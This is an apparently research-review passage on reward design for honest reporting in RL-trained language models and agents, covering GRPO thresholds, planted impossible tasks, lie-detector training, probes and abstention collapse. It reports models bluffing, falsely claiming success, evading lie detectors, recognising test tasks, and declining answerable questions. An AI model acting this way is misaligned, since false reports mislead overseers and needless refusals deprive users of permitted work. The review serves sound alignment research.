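| Share of runs checked | λ must exceed, at u = 0.4 | λ must exceed, at u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.6 | 89.1 |
| 5% | 7.6 | 17.1 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A penalty that applies to only one false claim in ten has to be ten times as large to lower the average reward by the same amount. When u = 0.4 and a tenth of the runs are checked, a small reward for admitting failure (h = 0.1) lowers the required penalty from 3.6 to 2.6.

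This scheme also avoids much of the harm that large penalties do to honest agents. If a test wrongly fails good work, the agent loses the point for success, but it is penalized only if the careful check is wrong too.

These averages leave out a problem with GRPO. If a group of eight attempts all end in false claims and the developer checks a tenth of runs at random, there's a 43% chance that none of the eight gets checked. The model then has to learn from rare, large penalties, but GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes much of their size. In a group of eight, no attempt can have an advantage below about −2.65 after that division, whether the penalty is 4 or 400. A developer who relies on rare penalties should leave the division out.

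Egashira and colleagues tried something similar by switching to a correct grader at regular intervals, with no extra penalty. Using it on one step in ten was mostly enough to help the models that would otherwise have stalled, though the model that had learned to write fake code needed it on every second step. In most cases the models still kept the bad habit that the flawed grader rewarded, but combined it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both graders. By analogy, occasional correct grading might keep an agent's work good without stopping it from claiming success every time, unless the correct grader also penalizes false claims.

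The answer also depends on how much the careful check catches. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training with GRPO against a lie detector could produce models that evaded the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. Models learned honesty instead if the detector caught enough lies or if training kept them close enough to their starting point.

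Better tests can help less than expected in practice. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* applied newly written tests to a sample of wrong fixes that the original tests had passed. The new tests caught 25% of them. Another 52% were for tasks that had no new tests, and the remaining 23% passed again. If u had been 0.4, the new tests would have lowered it only to about 0.3.

### Including tasks that can't be done

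A developer can also include impossible tasks, such as refunding an order that doesn't exist. Any claim of success on such a task is false, so the grader can't mistake bad work for good. It only has to tell whether the agent's report claims success or admits failure, and it can safely give credit for every admission.

This can encourage honesty on ordinary tasks too, if the agent can't tell which ones are planted. Suppose an agent has failed and there is a probability m that its task was planted. Admitting failure earns h on a planted task and nothing on an ordinary one. Claiming success loses λ on a planted task and earns u on an ordinary one. Admission pays better when

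m > u/(u + h + λ)

With u = 0.4, h = 1 and no penalty, m has to exceed 29%. The share of all tasks that are planted can be smaller than that, because planted tasks make up a larger share of failures. If a tenth of tasks are planted and the agent fails a fifth of the others, planted tasks account for 36% of its failures, which is enough. If it fails half of the others, they account for only 18%, which is too little. A penalty of 1 on planted tasks would lower the requirement to 17%, so 18% would be just enough.

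The developer also has to stop the agent from calling every hard task impossible. Bottman and Oblomkov report that, for this reason, Peng and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for wrongly rejecting problems. Peng and colleagues also worked out when declaring a problem unsolvable earns a higher reward than attempting it.

It is easy to make a task impossible. Smyth and colleagues describe a study by Guo and colleagues (2026) that did this with broken tools, missing files and decoy sources, and found that agents hid the obstacle and reported success. The study tested agents but didn't train them. The effect of training on such tasks is harder to judge, since OpenAI had already reported using them before its GPT-5.6 models produced their misleading file reviews. Developers now also look for the problem in their finished models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for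 the Claude 5 models (the safety reports published with them) include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviours found in coding work. But scores for a finished model can't show what training on impossible tasks contributed.

A model that can recognise planted tasks may learn to be honest only on those. For such a model, m is 1 on planted tasks and 0 on the rest. Its best policy is therefore to admit failure on the planted tasks and bluff on the others, which would make its record on the planted tasks look perfect.

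Models may already be capable of this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training environments that are easy to exploit from harder ones, and that this distinction grew during training. Models might spot a broken tool or a missing file just as easily.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no training method that relies only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent might instead learn to give the answers that its evaluator would judge to be true. As long as the evaluator is always right, this agent behaves exactly like an honest one, so the feedback is the same for both. The theorem doesn't show that dishonesty is likely.

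Planted tasks should therefore look as much like ordinary ones as possible. For example, Bottman and Oblomkov made solvable logic puzzles unsolvable by changing one element of a single rule, which left the facts and the number of rules the same. The equivalent for a customer-service agent might be an ordinary refund request with one necessary record removed from the database.

A developer can also test for the problem by carefully checking ordinary tasks to find ones the agent failed, then comparing its reports on those with its reports on planted tasks. If training makes the agent admit failure more often only on the planted tasks, the agent has probably learned to recognise them.

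## Does training end where the arithmetic predicts?

The thresholds so far compare the average rewards of two reports at a single moment. During training, a model gets better at its tasks, and what it learns on one task changes how it answers others. A run can therefore end differently than the initial comparison predicts. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated a threshold before training, set rewards on both sides of it, and checked which runs ended with an honest model.

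### A claim that no test can confirm

The paper's opening example is code review. A model reads a specification and a Python function and decides whether the function is correct. One function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but it has n − 2 where it needs n − 1. The model can answer BUGGY and name an input that exposes the bug. If the progression starts at 1 and goes up by 2, the fifth term should be 9 but the function returns 7, so a program can confirm the bug by running the function alongside a correct version. No set of tests can confirm the answer CORRECT, because a function can pass every test and still fail on some other input.

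CORRECT earns a fixed reward b on any function. BUGGY earns r if the model's counterexample works and nothing otherwise. On a faulty function, CORRECT is a bluff that always earns b, while BUGGY with a counterexample is an honest attempt that earns r with probability p, the rate at which the model's counterexamples work. Bottman and Oblomkov had hidden tests that would have caught the faulty functions, but they deliberately left those tests out of the reward so that each faulty function stands in for one that real tests would miss.

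A model that may decline a question gets a certain reward for saying "I don't know" and an uncertain one for answering. Here the false all-clear brings the certain reward, and the model has to earn the reward for honesty. An agent would be in a similar position if its grader accepted most claims of success but credited an admission of failure only when the agent backed it with evidence, such as the error that stopped it.

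Most of the runs used logic puzzles instead of code, because a program can generate puzzles freely and check every answer exactly. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. Answering DERIVABLE earns 1 with a valid proof and b = 0.6 without one. Answering UNDERIVABLE earns r if the model also correctly lists everything that does follow, and 0 otherwise. The bluff is to answer DERIVABLE when the goal doesn't follow. A run's honesty is the share of puzzles with underivable goals, held out from training, that the model calls UNDERIVABLE.

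The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, were trained for 30 to 200 steps, and answered each question in a single reply. None used tools or worked through a long task, so applying the results to agents is an extrapolation.

### Which answer does a group reinforce?

Suppose GRPO samples n answers about one faulty function, and k of them are bluffs. Each bluff earns b and each attempt earns pr on average, so the group's average reward is

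[kb + (n − k)pr]/n

Subtracting this from the reward for each kind of answer gives the expected advantages:

- Bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- Attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

A group that contains attempts and bluffs in any proportion reinforces the attempts on average if pr is greater than b, and the bluffs if pr is smaller. Honesty should therefore survive training when pr/b is above 1. This is Chow's rule with the sure payoff going to the dishonest answer. It is also the condition a × h > u for an agent whose grader credits only some admissions, with p, r and b replacing a, h and u.

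One of the code models started with p = 0.735 and earned 0.3 for a bluff. By this rule, a working counterexample has to earn more than 0.3/0.735, or about 0.41. A reward of 0.51 gives a ratio of 1.25, and a reward of 0.388 gives 0.95.

These formulas leave out GRPO's original division by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that the division would move the threshold on their easier puzzles from pr/b = 1 to about 0.77, the point where r equals b. When r is only slightly larger than b, a group whose attempts all succeed has almost identical rewards, so dividing by their small spread turns a tiny difference into a large push towards honesty. They didn't train any models this way, but a developer using standard GRPO can't assume that the threshold is at 1.

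### Where honesty broke in seven conditions

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on two levels of logic puzzle, two code models and a set of school mathematics problems. They also gave each puzzle model extra training that raised p, then tested it again. The extra training rewarded only valid proofs and lists, not unproved claims, and the models stayed at least 90% honest throughout. Where a developer can check both answers, not rewarding unchecked claims avoids the problem.

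A run counted as surviving if it ended at least 60% honest and as collapsed if it ended at most 20% honest. The table includes only ratios at which every run had the same outcome, and shows the ones closest to the threshold.

| Condition | p before training | All collapsed at pr/b = | All survived at pr/b = | Runs at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2 and 4 |
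| Easier puzzles, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1 and 1 |
| Harder puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1 and 2 |
| Harder puzzles, after extra training | 0.77 | None | 1.07 | 0 and 3 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2 and 1 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. That is a good result for a rule with no adjustable constants, but several of these tests locate the threshold only roughly. On code, the true threshold could be anywhere between 0.95 and 2, and each bound comes from a single run.

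The tightest comparison holds the reward fixed and changes p. With r set at 1.39 times b, the harder-puzzle model had a ratio of 0.92, and none of its three runs survived. After the extra training raised p from 0.66 to 0.77, the same reward gave a ratio of 1.07, and all three runs survived. The two versions started out about equally honest, at 94% and 97%. But the extra training changed more than p, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the success rate.

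The mathematics test gave the model the more familiar choice between answering and declining. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. Adding λ to all three payoffs leaves the advantages unchanged and puts the payoffs in the same form as before, with b = λ for declining and r = 1 + λ for a right answer. With p = 0.701, the break-even penalty is p/(1 − p) = 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.34. The model should keep answering if λ is below this value and end up declining everything if λ is above it. Before training, it declined 2% of the held-out problems.

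| Penalty | Multiple of the break-even penalty | pr/b | Problems declined after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1/4 | 1.90 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 0.78 | At least 99% (both runs) |

The run at 1.25 times the break-even penalty kept answering, although the arithmetic predicted it would stop. At that penalty, answering raises the expected reward only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The model's accuracy started at 70% and passed 75% within 40 steps. At four times the break-even penalty, the model needed 90% accuracy but had reached only 77% to 80% when it stopped answering.

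At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A score-maximiser that judged each problem separately would have kept answering those. At the two penalties below break-even, the model answered most of the problems it should have declined. The average success rate predicted whether the model would answer or decline, but the model mostly didn't learn which problems to decline.

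Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar boundary in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, using a small network that navigates mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1, and reaching a safe square, which was easier, earned less. When the safe square earned 0.3 or more, the network soon went there every time. By trying different rewards, they found that training could produce a useful policy if the safe square earned less than the network's success rate at reaching the goal. Bottman and Oblomkov instead calculated their threshold in advance.

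### A race between bluffing and improving

The starting value of p can be misleading, as the mathematics run in which the model kept answering shows. A run that starts below the threshold can cross it if training raises the success rate fast enough.

To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov built a second reward for the logic puzzles, called the lottery. It rewards the answer UNDERIVABLE at random, with probability equal to the model's starting success rate, whether or not the supporting list is correct. At the start, an honest answer receives the same average reward under the lottery as under the real checker, but the lottery gives no extra reward for getting better.

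At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier puzzles, an honest answer initially earned about 0.57 on average, against 0.6 for a bluff. In the four runs that used the checker, honesty fell from about 99% to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. In all four runs that used the lottery, honesty ended at 1% or less.

The success rate had to rise from 0.77 to 0.81 for honesty to become advantageous, and under the checker it reached 0.86 or 0.87. A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only the easy puzzles, so Bottman and Oblomkov compared its attempts late in training with the starting model's results on the same puzzles. The share of correct lists rose 12 points, about 11 from real improvement and about 1 from choosing easier puzzles.

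Below the threshold, each group that contains both bluffs and attempts makes bluffing more common, so the model makes fewer attempts. But it can improve only through the attempts it still makes. If its success rate crosses the threshold while it is still making enough of them, honesty recovers. If the attempts stop first, GRPO has nothing left to compare the bluffs with, and the collapse looks permanent.

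Runs below the threshold survived only when the ratio was close to it. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs under the checker survived, and at 0.80 all of them collapsed. The two runs at 0.93 were about equally honest for the first 30 steps, after which the run that eventually survived was the first to become still less honest. Early measurements from a single run may therefore be of little use in predicting where it will end.

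Bottman and Oblomkov also built a simulation of the race, fitted it to runs at other ratios, and recorded its prediction for the harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92 before those runs finished. The simulation predicted that each run under the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs under the checker survived, but they ended between 20% and 47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs. This is a modest test, with only three runs of each kind, though the prediction could easily have failed.

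One reason to check the evidence behind an agent's admissions of failure is that the agent can then earn more reward by improving its honest reports. If 70% of its admissions have sound evidence, a grader that credits only those will at first give the same reward as one that credits a random 70%. But under random crediting, better evidence would not raise the reward.

### Why honest runs can start by getting worse

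A model trained above the threshold should become more honest from the first step. On code, at a ratio of 1.25, two models first became less honest. Qwen2.5-Coder started by calling 66% of the faulty functions buggy, fell to none by step 30, and had recovered only to 39% by step 100. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 65% to 7% and was at 49% after 200 steps. Neither run reached the 60% needed to count as surviving, which is why the code models' results leave such a wide gap.

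The cause is the half of the training set in which the functions are correct. For those functions, CORRECT is the right answer and BUGGY earns nothing, so training on their groups pushes the model towards CORRECT. Early in training, this push carries over to the faulty functions. The simple comparison of pr with b leaves out this effect.

Bottman and Oblomkov derived a fuller condition for one training step, using averages for how updates on one function affect another. A step makes the model more honest on the faulty functions when

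p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. The extra term, κ (kappa), is the push from the correct functions relative to the push from the faulty ones:

κ = s × (W_o × c)/(W_t × b)

W_t and W_o measure how undecided the model is on the faulty and the correct functions, respectively. Each function adds x(1 − x), where x is the probability that the model answers BUGGY. This is a quarter when x is one half and zero when x is 0 or 1. The term c is how much more reward the model gets for the right verdict than for the wrong one on correct functions, and on code it equals b. The spillover, s, is 0 if updates on correct functions don't affect verdicts on faulty ones, and 1 if they affect those verdicts as much as updates on other faulty functions do.

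For Qwen2.5-Coder, s was 0.89 and W_o/W_t was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate, honesty should rise from the start only if pr/b exceeds about 2.1. As training goes on, the model settles on CORRECT for correct functions, so W_o shrinks and κ shrinks with it. The condition then reduces to the original comparison, and honesty can recover if the model still makes some attempts.

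Removing the correct functions from the training set should remove the dip, and it did in the one run that tested this. At the same ratio of 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder labeled 92% of the faulty functions buggy by step 10, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But training no longer discouraged it from labeling correct functions buggy, and by step 30 it did so every time.

Honesty dipped much less on the logic puzzles. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the easier-puzzle model fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then returned to at least 94%.

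The dip makes it hard to tell early on whether a run will recover. After 30 steps on code, Qwen2.5-Coder was at 0% both at a ratio of 1.25, where it later began to recover, and at 0.95, where it never did.

For agents, the counterpart of a correct function is a task the agent finished, where "done" is the right report. If the same spillover occurs, training on finished tasks will at first make the agent say "done" more often after failures too. But Bottman and Oblomkov measured this spillover only for one-word verdicts.

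### When the reward for honesty is too high

A larger reward for honest verdicts can do harm, although the simple comparison implies that it can only help. If the reward for working counterexamples is very large, training on faulty functions pushes the model towards BUGGY so strongly that the effect spills over and the model starts calling correct functions BUGGY too.

Bottman and Oblomkov used the spillover measured before training to predict that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.2 for both code models. They then trained each model once at a ratio of 2 and once at a ratio of 3.

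| Model | Correct functions called correct before training | After training at pr/b = 2 | After training at pr/b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models also caught more of the real bugs (93% and 87%), so anyone who tested them only on faulty functions would have judged these runs the best. Around step 40, the models had recognized even fewer of the correct functions as correct, at 13% and 30%.

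These false alarms never earned any reward, because a correct function has no valid counterexample and BUGGY therefore always scored 0 on it. A developer who rewards only accurate admissions of failure might still get an agent that reports failure on tasks it has completed, if the reward is high enough and the spillover is as strong as it was here.

Bottman and Oblomkov point to similar side effects in other research. Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to debug code with only unit tests as the reward learned to invent bugs in correct programs. After Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to stop agreeing with users' false statements, the share of true statements it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%.

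On code, the dip ends at a ratio of about 2.1 and the false alarms begin at about 2.2, so almost no reward avoids both. The logic puzzles allowed a wider range, because the right answer on a derivable puzzle earned more than a bluff, and it therefore took a higher ratio to draw the model away from it. The predicted ceiling there was about 4, and at the highest ratio tested, 3, the model still called 98% of derivable puzzles derivable.

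### Paying generously, then cutting the reward

A low reward for honesty fails mainly because the model starts with a low success rate and strong spillover. Training under a generous reward raises the success rate and weakens the spillover. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a ratio above 1, keeping the checker on, and cutting the reward once the model's improved success rate puts it above the threshold that applies at the lower reward.

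On the harder puzzles, the generous phase was the 200 steps of extra training described earlier, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. Three runs then continued from the resulting model for another 160 steps at the lower reward. At that reward, the original model's ratio was 0.92.

| | Lowest honesty at the lower reward | Final honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the lower reward from the start (three runs) | 4% to 15% | 20% to 47% |
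| Generous phase first (three runs) | 67% to 80% | 78% to 82% |

The comparison somewhat favors the schedule, because the scheduled models trained for 360 steps in total and the others for 160. The original model's runs were still recovering at the end, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. All three scheduled runs came from the same starting model.

On the easier puzzles, one model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then 100 steps at 0.95. It stayed between 89% and 99% honest after the ratio dropped. Bluffs briefly returned, reaching about 8% of its answers on underivable puzzles in training, but by then honest attempts earned more, and the bluffs declined again.

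When the generous phase used the lottery instead of the checker, the success rate stayed at 0.76. After the reward was cut, honesty dropped to 29% and then recovered to 83%. The model's success rate was below its threshold at the time of the cut, but the model still ended up honest, so it may not be necessary to wait until the success rate passes the threshold before cutting the reward.

Arora and colleagues tied the reward to success differently, by keeping the reward for the safe square at a fixed multiple of the network's current success rate. This prevents the safe option from becoming too attractive while the network is still bad at the maze. Applying either schedule to an agent would mean measuring its success rate regularly during training and adjusting the rewards accordingly.

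### Does a collapsed model still know the answer?

A collapsed model calls nearly every puzzle derivable. It may have lost the ability to distinguish derivable puzzles from underivable ones, or it may be bluffing, meaning that it can still distinguish them but gives the same verdict anyway.

Bottman and Oblomkov examined the models' internal workings with a linear probe. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe takes only these numbers as input, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, here puzzles whose answers they knew. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

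*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a more powerful probe might learn to solve the task itself instead of revealing what the model has already computed. This probe is only a weighted sum, so it is much less able to do that.

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted the probe on the easier-puzzle model before training with the bluffing rewards, and the probe was 99% accurate. They then applied it, with its weights unchanged, to ten collapsed models trained from that one. The chance that the probe scored a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one (the AUROC) was still 92% to 99%. The collapsed models still contained information about whether a puzzle was derivable, in roughly the same form as before training, although their answers no longer showed it.

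The scores had moved, however. A positive score means "derivable". Underivable puzzles averaged between −9 and −18 in the models that stayed honest, but between +2 and +13 in the collapsed models, where derivable puzzles averaged at least +22. With its original cutoff, the probe now classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. The AUROC doesn't show this shift because it measures only ranking and doesn't depend on a cutoff, as Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*.

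The shift may mean that the model keeps a record of the truth and overrides it when it answers. Or the probe may partly measure how strongly the model leans towards each verdict, and training may have pushed every puzzle towards DERIVABLE without changing their order. Bottman and Oblomkov took the activations just before the model wrote its verdict, so a mixture of the two is quite possible. Either way, the model could still distinguish the puzzles.

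That still doesn't show that the model knew its answer was false. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief: it should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in deciding what to write. The probe result is mainly evidence of accuracy, on one kind of puzzle. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise notes that a property can be read from a model that doesn't use it. Researchers could test for use by changing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the verdict changes.

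Research on a different kind of training suggests that such information can become usable again. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) studied models that started making up answers to questions beyond their knowledge after being trained on example answers. Probes fitted before this training still separated answerable from unanswerable questions afterward, and about 60 updates of honesty training restored much of the models' honesty. A collapsed puzzle model may be similarly easy to repair with examples of honest answers, even though its own reward can no longer repair it.

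The word "bluff" can also imply intent to mislead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes three levels of deception. A stick insect deceives passively, through its shape. A dog that has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden shows a conditioned response. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would act differently against a different opponent.

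A model that gives the same verdict on every puzzle seems much more likely to be bluffing in the weaker sense used so far, which doesn't require any intention to mislead, than in the stronger sense, which does. To find evidence of the stronger sense, researchers would have to tell the model that someone will check its unproved claims, then test whether it becomes more honest. Bottman and Oblomkov report no such test, but the late o3 checkpoint did change its behaviour when documents changed what it believed its grader wanted.

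## Why can paying for admissions teach a model to give up?

Rewarding a model for admitting failure can teach it to stop trying. This happened to the maze network that always went to the safe square and to the school mathematics model that declined even the problems it could solve. Larger language models can also start declining many problems, even when the reward for declining is so low that, by the threshold formula, they should answer nearly everything.

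### A small reward and a sudden drop

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model several times on factual questions, changing only the reward for declining to answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. When the reward for declining was also −1, the model answered almost every question. At −0.9, the share it answered dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further, to −0.75, −0.5 and 0, made little difference.

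If declining earns r, answering pays better when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. At r = −0.9 that threshold is only 0.05, so the model should have declined nothing but its most hopeless guesses. Over the next part of the range, the threshold triples and the model barely responds:

| Reward for declining | Answering pays when q is above | Answered, Natural Questions | Answered, PopQA | Answered, TriviaQA |
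|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 52% | 19% | 74% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 47% | 23% | 73% |

Two other models behaved much the same. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the answer rate varied by less than five percentage points across these three rewards.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses to each question. Suppose four are wrong, earning −1 each, and one declines to answer. If declining also earns −1, all five rewards are equal and its advantage is 0. If declining earns −0.9, the group's average is −0.98 and its standard deviation is 0.04, so declining gets an advantage of 0.08/0.04 = +2. If declining earns 0, the average is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantage is again +2. Raising the reward for declining from −1 to −0.9 therefore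 gives it the full advantage, and in groups like this one, raising it further adds nothing.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that such groups are common early in training. They trained two models with the rewards of TruthRL, a 2025 method that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Most groups in which the model declined at least once, but not every time, contained wrong answers and no right ones, so declining always had a positive advantage in those groups. With batches of 64 questions, one model soon declined every question. Every group then had identical rewards, and learning stopped. Larger batches avoided a complete collapse, though the share of right answers still fell sharply at first.

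Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Under their remedy, declining to answer earns a point only if no response in the group is right. Otherwise it loses a point, just like a wrong answer. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use ordinary pass/fail rewards, so a group of only wrong answers and refusals gets all zeros and doesn't push the model toward either. In the second, every question uses the new reward.

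Here is how Llama-3.1-8B did on Natural Questions under each scheme:

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Pass/fail | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The pass/fail row directly supports the incentive argument. Training with that reward eliminated "I don't know" answers, including in a Qwen model that had declined 32.5% of the questions before training. The model also gave many more right answers, and neither of the schemes that rewarded declining kept most of that gain.

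Gao and colleagues also tried using only pass/fail rewards in the first stage. The model stopped declining to answer, and the second stage didn't restore this behavior, even though declining now earned a full point on any question that the model got wrong every time. GRPO had no refusals left to reinforce. An agent that has been through long pass/fail training may likewise have no admissions of failure left to reinforce. Its developer might have to reintroduce them, perhaps with example reports, before rewarding them could have any effect.

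### Why the model doesn't start answering again

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should stop a collapse before it goes too far. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain why this penalty can fail. Their argument doesn't depend on GRPO's division.

Suppose a model is right 25% of the time on hard questions, which make up four-fifths of its training set, and 95% of the time on easy ones. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4.5 and declining earns 0, so answering scores better than declining on average only when the chance of being right is above 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. Answering a hard question earns −3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one earns about +0.7. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones, which averages +0.15 points per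 question over the whole set, compared with about −2.4 for answering everything.

Che and colleagues show that training would bring the model close to this best policy if it could adjust the model's tendency to answer each question separately. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question. There are more hard questions than easy ones, and answering them loses more reward, so training lowers the model's overall tendency to answer, including on easy questions.

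To see why the model then gets stuck, let p be the probability that it answers a question. Che and colleagues write this as p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where training adjusts the number v. A large positive v means that the model nearly always answers, and a large negative v means that it nearly always declines. The two forces on v are

- from the reward: p(1 − p) × [(1 + λ)q − λ]
- from the penalty for moving away: −p(1 − p) × β(v − v₀)

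Here v₀ is the original model's value and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first bracket is the average reward for answering, so on an easy question it still pushes the model towards answering. The second force pulls v back towards v₀ and grows as v moves further away. But both forces are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half of the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers one time in ten thousand. By then, almost no force is left to move the model in either direction.

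The reward's push weakens because the model hardly ever gives an answer for training to score. The pull back toward the original model weakens because the usual penalty, the KL divergence, averages over what the trained model does, so answers it has stopped giving add almost nothing. The total penalty for declining everything is therefore limited. If the original model answered 88% of the time, the penalty is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. With β at 0.05, which is at the high end of normal practice, the model loses about 0.1 points by declining everything, while it loses about 2.1 by answering 88% of the questions in this example. Swapping the two models in the KL formula would make the penalty grow without limit as the probability of answering approaches 0, but developers don't normally use this version.

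A developer watching only the average reward might not notice that the model was learning to give up. In this example, the average would climb from about −2.4 towards 0, quickly at first and then more slowly, as it would in a successful training run. To see the problem, the developer would have to track the share of questions the model answered.

### Silencing questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a mix of factual questions much like the one above. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "decline", so they could read the exact probability that it would answer. They scored each response against the average of the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation.

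They then measured the effect on 500 questions that the model was good at and hadn't seen in training. In all three runs, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When they made the model answer anyway, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer correctly. For at least 432 of the 500 questions, its accuracy was clearly above the 82% threshold at every check, so answering would have earned more than declining.

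Che and colleagues traced the collapse to the reward signal from the hard questions by repeating each run with the same random choices but without that signal. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 throughout. At the end of training, the reward's gradient (its total push on the model's parameters) had a size of 108 in the control and 0 in the collapsed models, where the restoring force was below a billionth.

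One run with a 7-billion-parameter model partly recovered. Given the option to decline, this model initially answered only about half of the questions it could get right. It collapsed by step 10, and its chance of answering stayed near one in ten thousand for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median chance of answering returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model was still declining many questions. The theory allows for recovery because the small remaining training signal slowly improves the model's ability to tell which questions it can get right, but it predicts that this can take extremely long. The smaller models never recovered in their 8,000 steps.

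Che and colleagues designed their training mix so that answering everything loses points. They tested only models from the Qwen2.5 family, and none that decline in their own words. Their proofs assume a simpler model than an ordinary language model, so the training runs are stronger evidence than the proofs.

This condition is common, though. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of hard factual questions that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. When it launched, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. The others would have scored at least as well by declining every question.

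How far this carries over to agents depends on when the agent gives up. If the reward doesn't penalize effort, an agent that tries and then reports honestly gets at least as much reward as one that quits at once. The risk of training an agent to quit is greatest early on, when many failed runs still end in false claims. A run that quits immediately and admits it scores higher than those runs, and since every token in a run gets the same advantage, training reinforces the quitting along with the admission. If quitting becomes the usual behavior before the agent learns to report its failed attempts honestly, few successful runs remain to reinforce trying. None of these studies tested this on long tasks.

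### How a penalty of 9 becomes a penalty of 1

The division by the standard deviation causes another problem once answers have become rare. Suppose that seven responses in a group of eight decline and earn 0, and the eighth is an answer. Its advantage depends only on whether it is right:

| The single answer | Reward | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 |
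| Wrong, λ = 1 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 4.5 | −4.5 | −0.56 | 1.49 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 9 | −9 | −1.125 | 2.98 | −2.65 |

The size of the penalty cancels, as it does in any group with only two different rewards. In general the advantage is plus or minus √(G − 1), where G is the size of the group. The average push towards answering is then

√(G − 1) × (2q − 1)

which is positive whenever q is above 1/2. The developer may have set a threshold of 0.82 or 0.9, but training behaves as if the penalty were 1. Take a question the model gets right 70% of the time. With a penalty of 4.5, answering it loses 0.65 points on average, yet in these groups training makes the model more likely to answer it.

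The same cancellation applies to an agent that earns h for admitting failure. In a group with one claim of success and seven admissions, the claim gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, for any penalty and any h below 1 that the developer chooses.

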